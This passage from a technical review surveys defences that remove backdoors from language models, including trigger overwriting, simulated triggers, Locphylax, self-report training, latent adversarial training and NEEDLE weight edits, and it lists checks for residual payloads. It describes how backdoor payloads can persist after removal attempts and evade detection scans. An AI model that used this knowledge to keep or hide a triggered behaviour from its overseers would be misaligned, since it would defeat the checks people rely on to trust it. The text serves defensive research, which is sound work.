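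A matched control should show the same tendency, so the comparison stays fair but becomes less sensitive. In the worked example, if Model A and the control both broke off half the time for this reason, the excess after one token would fall from 0.641 to about 0.32. The tester can estimate the effect by supplying an equally strange opening unrelated to the payload and recording how often each model abandons it.

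Asking the model whether it wrote the opening is a less reliable check. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of inserted messages that described misaligned actions, but Wang and colleagues couldn't measure how often it wrongly denied writing its own messages, because they had no comparable ones that it had written. On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful work. Hidden formatting tags also affected some answers. Only four of the models in the main experiment identified insertions better than chance, so detection may matter little in the much smaller models that most backdoor studies use.

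## What removes a payload and not only its opening?

Clean fine-tuning affects a backdoor only as a side effect. Other methods train against the backdoor directly, which means activating it during training with the true trigger, a reconstruction of it, or changes to the model's internal activity. Researchers have judged most of these methods by attack success rate (ASR), which can't distinguish a removed payload from one that only fails to start.

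### Overwriting a known trigger

An owner who knows the trigger could train the model to make its triggered replies less probable. A triggered reply may also contain a good answer after the payload, however, and this training would suppress both. *Simulate and Eliminate* proposes overwriting instead. The owner inserts the trigger $t$ into ordinary prompts $x$ and trains the model to give the ordinary reply $y$, minimising

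$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi(y \mid x \oplus t),$$

where $\oplus$ means that the trigger is added to the prompt. The trigger has made the payload's first token very probable, so the loss pushes hard against it. Every later loss term follows the start of an ordinary reply, and the model never sees a payload that has already begun. Ordinary refusal training has the same gap. Overwriting could therefore leave the later tokens intact even with the true trigger. Min and colleagues' image classifiers did resist retuning after this kind of cleaning, but a single label has no later tokens.

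The team tested overwriting on Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B. Each model was backdoored with two datasets to open its reply with a fixed insult. The table also covers two versions of overwriting for unknown triggers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Method | What the owner knows | ASR after | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.97–100% | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | Nothing | 94.9–99.9% | −0.4 to +1.1 |
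| Overwriting | Trigger | 0–0.02% | −0.9 to +0.6 |
| Simulated trigger | Payload | 0–0.34% | −2.8 to −0.2 |
| Simulated trigger | First payload token | 0–0.13% | −4.5 to −2.1 |

Overwriting did less well in a later comparison, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026), which installed six backdoors each in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. Overwriting cut the ASR to 1% or less when the payload was an insult or a stock refusal, but left it at 84% to 91.5% when the payload was a secret key inserted into code. The overwriting data were general instructions, so the models may have learned to ignore the trigger only outside coding tasks.

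### Simulating an unknown trigger

If the owner knows the payload but not the trigger, *Simulate and Eliminate* first builds a substitute for the trigger. The owner freezes the model, places adjustable vectors, called a parrot prompt, before each ordinary prompt, and trains the vectors until they make the model produce the payload. The owner then freezes the vectors and trains the model to give ordinary replies when they are present, as in overwriting.

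The method brought the ASR close to zero even when only the payload's first token was known. This makes it practical, since a scanner such as BAIT might supply that token. The result is also consistent with the possibility that the training blocks only the opening, because a parrot prompt trained on one token need not affect the rest. The method assumes that the payload starts the reply, so it doesn't directly cover a flaw halfway through a program. In the main experiments, the team measured the cleaned models' ASR and general performance but did not retrain or prefill them.

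### Gathering unknown backdoors around a known one

Locphylax requires no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, presented it at the ACL conference. Like Huang and colleagues' defence for agents, it begins by installing new backdoors in the suspect model. The defender chooses two triggers and trains the model to answer both with the same fixed phrase. An extra loss pulls their internal representations together:

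$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{k=1}^{2} \frac{1}{|I_k|} \sum_{i \in I_k} \left( \lVert h_i - \mu_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert h_i - \mu_2 \rVert^2 \right).$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of examples with trigger $k$, $h_i$ is the final-layer activity for example $i$, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average activities for the two triggers. In the team's experiments, the activity for the attacker's trigger moved into the same region, and that trigger began producing the defender's phrase. The defender then trains the model to give normal replies to prompts containing the two known triggers. This also removes the response to the attacker's unknown trigger.

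The main test used Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on a sentiment task, where the payload was one extra word at the start of the answer. Locphylax cut the average ASR to 5.9%, 2.9% and 4.4%, respectively, while clean fine-tuning left it at 41%, 90% and 90%. The abstract reports an average of 4.41% across multiple benchmarks, but this is the mean of the three Locphylax figures from the sentiment task. Because the payload was only one word, it had almost no later part for the defence to miss. In separate tests on compliance payloads and wrong news categories, the ASR with Locphylax was at most 8.25%.

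Lin and colleagues also tried a payload that came after a refusal. Locphylax reduced its ASR to zero in both models tested, but with only 26 samples, the true rate could still be about 11%. Clean fine-tuning alone had reduced the ASR to 7.7% in one of the models, so this backdoor may have been fairly fragile. By contrast, *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a compliance backdoor with a delayed payload survived all seven defences tested.

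The team examined the model's internals only around the first stage. They switched off the selectivity of individual attention heads, which move information between positions, and found that the layers most important to the original trigger changed once the new backdoors were in place. This supports the idea that the trigger was redirected, but it doesn't show whether the original payload's later tokens remained. The team did not retrain or prefill the cleaned models.

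*BackFlush* (2026) also reports that adding and then removing auxiliary data eliminates earlier backdoors, but the effect may not extend to every payload. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) installed up to eight backdoors together in models from three families, then trained each model to ignore one trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Two backdoors with fixed sentences as payloads stayed near full strength when the team removed backdoors of other types. The same amount of training without any triggers left the attack success rates unchanged. All the triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so transfer between less similar triggers could be weaker.

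### Training a model to report its trigger

*From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a backdoored model to name its own trigger. Shen and Cheng also worked on BAIT, which looks for the payload instead.

They begin by reversing the model's fine-tuning examples, so that it learns to produce the prompt from the reply. This links the payload back to prompts that contain the trigger. Reinforcement learning follows. The model receives a request without the trigger and proposes a phrase that might make it misbehave. The team adds the phrase to ten requests and gives them to a frozen copy of the model. The reward is

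$$R = \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{ASR}} \left(1 + R_{\text{length}}\right),$$

where $R_{\text{ASR}}$ is the share of the ten replies that show the payload and $R_{\text{length}}$ is higher for shorter phrases. Because successful guesses are rare at first, the training stores good ones and reuses them. The team finally adds the five best phrases to requests, pairs these with safe replies, and retrains the model.

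The insecure-code backdoor was in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and the others were in Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares the method with *BEEAR* (2024), which searches for changes to the model's internal activity that bring out the payload, then trains the model to reply safely despite them.

| Payload | ASR before | After self-report training | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 79.4% | 4.7% | 18.2% |
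| Compliance, learned from harmless examples | 67.3% | 5.1% | 42.0% |
| Answers outside the permitted topic | 85.4% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Gibberish | 100% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Insecure code | 53.6% | 0% | 48.2% |

The reported average reduction of 73.18% is in percentage points. The average ASR fell from about 77% to 4%. BEEAR did better on two backdoors but greatly reduced general performance. In the gibberish model, for example, it cut the score on a harder version of MMLU from 39.7% to 11.9%.

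These results are strong for open-ended payloads, but the defender needs to know what behaviour to look for so that a judge can score it. The reversal step and the final retraining also use the original poisoned dataset, so the method suits a company that fine-tuned a model on someone else's data better than a user who downloaded a finished model.

The recovered phrase doesn't have to be the true trigger either. The coding model proposed many ordinary phrases that also produced insecure code. Its rate of insecure code without the trigger fell from 17.3% to zero, so the training probably made its code more secure in general. Shen and colleagues tested attack success rate and general performance, but not whether the payload returned after retraining or prefilling.

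### Training against internal activity

Latent adversarial training needs no trigger, even a reconstructed one. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into an early part $f_\theta$, which turns the prompt into activations, and a later part $g_\theta$, which turns them into a reply. They find a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes a harmful reply $\tilde{y}$ more probable:

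$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\big).$$

They then train the model to give the safe reply $y$ despite this change:

$$\min_\theta L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta^{*}),\, y\big).$$

The team applied the change at the prompt's positions, where a real trigger would first take effect. They perturbed four layers at once and combined the method with direct preference optimisation.

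They tested latent adversarial training on five models with compliance backdoors, using general harmful text because they assumed the payload was only vaguely known. They measured safety with a reward model's score rather than ASR. In one model, the average score with the trigger present rose from −12.9 before training to −8.7 after preference optimisation alone, and to 2.7 with latent adversarial training added. After latent adversarial training, the trigger still lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.9 points in four of the models.

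Sheshadri and colleagues also ran prefilling and retraining tests, but on models without backdoors. Ordinary refusal training cut the success rate of prefilling on Llama-3-8B from 48.8% to 13.5%, and a version that included latent adversarial training cut it to 6.8%. In models trained to forget hazardous knowledge, repeated training on two examples restored 74.7% of the lost performance, or 59.9% if the forgetting stage had included latent adversarial training. Latent adversarial training may reach deeper than ordinary training, but it doesn't guarantee erasure.

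Kim and colleagues edit the weights instead of training them. Their method, NEEDLE, requires the true trigger. It subtracts the average activity during ordinary replies from the average during triggered ones to obtain a backdoor direction $b$. It then changes the matrices $W$ that write to the residual stream:

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top} W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2},$$

where $u$ is the part of $b$ that doesn't overlap with directions involved in refusal. After the edit, $b^{\top}W' = 0$, so these matrices can no longer write along $b$. The averages cover all the tokens in a reply and the edit applies at every position, so NEEDLE has a better chance than overwriting of affecting later tokens.

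NEEDLE reduced the average ASR to 1.7% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen, and to zero for the code payload that survived overwriting. ASR was highest for the stock refusal, at up to 15.5%, probably because NEEDLE deliberately preserves refusals. The edit is designed to make triggered and ordinary replies overlap along $b$, so their overlap in a plot of the edited Gemma's activity is expected. NEEDLE still needs the retraining test that exposed Fu and Gao's edited model.

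### Teaching a model to leave a payload

Safety recovery examples teach a model to refuse after a harmful answer has begun. The counterpart for a backdoor would supply the start of the payload and train the model to return to an ordinary reply, and it could otherwise use the same objective as Qi and colleagues. If the payload's second token has a probability of 0.95 after the first, each example that supplies only the first token pushes directly against the second with a weight of 0.95. Overwriting applies no such direct push, because the payload's first token never appears in the training replies.

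As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tried this on a backdoor. The closest idea is a proposal by He and colleagues to train models to recover from bad replies.

The method requires some knowledge of the payload, which a scanner such as BAIT might provide if the payload is a fixed string. The scanner sometimes gets part of the text wrong, but the defender could supply the first token or two and let the suspect model generate the rest. Some of the examples should include the trigger or a simulated one, in case it helps the model continue the payload.

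Insecure code is much harder to remove. Safe code may begin with the same token, so training the model to turn away at that token could damage its ordinary coding. CodeScan can recover a recurring insecure structure, but only for the kinds of code that the defender thinks to scan.

Existing safety recovery examples already provide most of what is needed to remove compliance payloads, because the payload is a harmful answer and the defender can write examples without knowing the trigger. They might work less well in a backdoored model than in an ordinary chat model if the trigger keeps making compliance more likely after the opening.

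### Checks before calling a model clean

A trigger can still cause a different error when its attack success rate (ASR) is low. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) explains that training a text classifier away from the attacker's label raises the scores of all the other labels, including wrong ones. The trigger may then lead to a new wrong label, which the original ASR doesn't include. Comparing the model's whole output distribution with and without the trigger would reveal this.

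| Check | What the defender needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ASR and payload probability on triggered prompts | Trigger and payload | A trigger that now produces a different bad output |
| Output distributions with and without the trigger | Trigger | Later payload tokens that the model no longer reaches |
| Prefilling with the payload's opening | Payload and a control | A payload whose own tokens the training suppressed, or an opening that the model abandons as out of place |
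| Brief retraining on the payload, measured at the first few updates | Payload examples and a control | Backdoors with other payloads, or a remnant too weak to beat a control that learns quickly |
| Lenses, probes and weight differences | The weights, and for some methods the base model | Remnants in a form that the tool can't decode |
| A scan for fixed continuations | Token probabilities | Open-ended payloads, and fixed ones that have become less rigid |

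If the original base model is public and trustworthy, the defender can make a never-backdoored control by giving the base model the same clean training and removal treatment as the suspect model. The control needs the treatment too because the treatment may itself change how easily a model learns the payload. The defender should also check that the suspect model can still do its ordinary tasks.

A defender who knows neither the trigger nor the payload can run only the last two checks in the table. BAIT missed many intact backdoors in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, so a clean scan after an attempted removal is weak evidence that the payload is gone.
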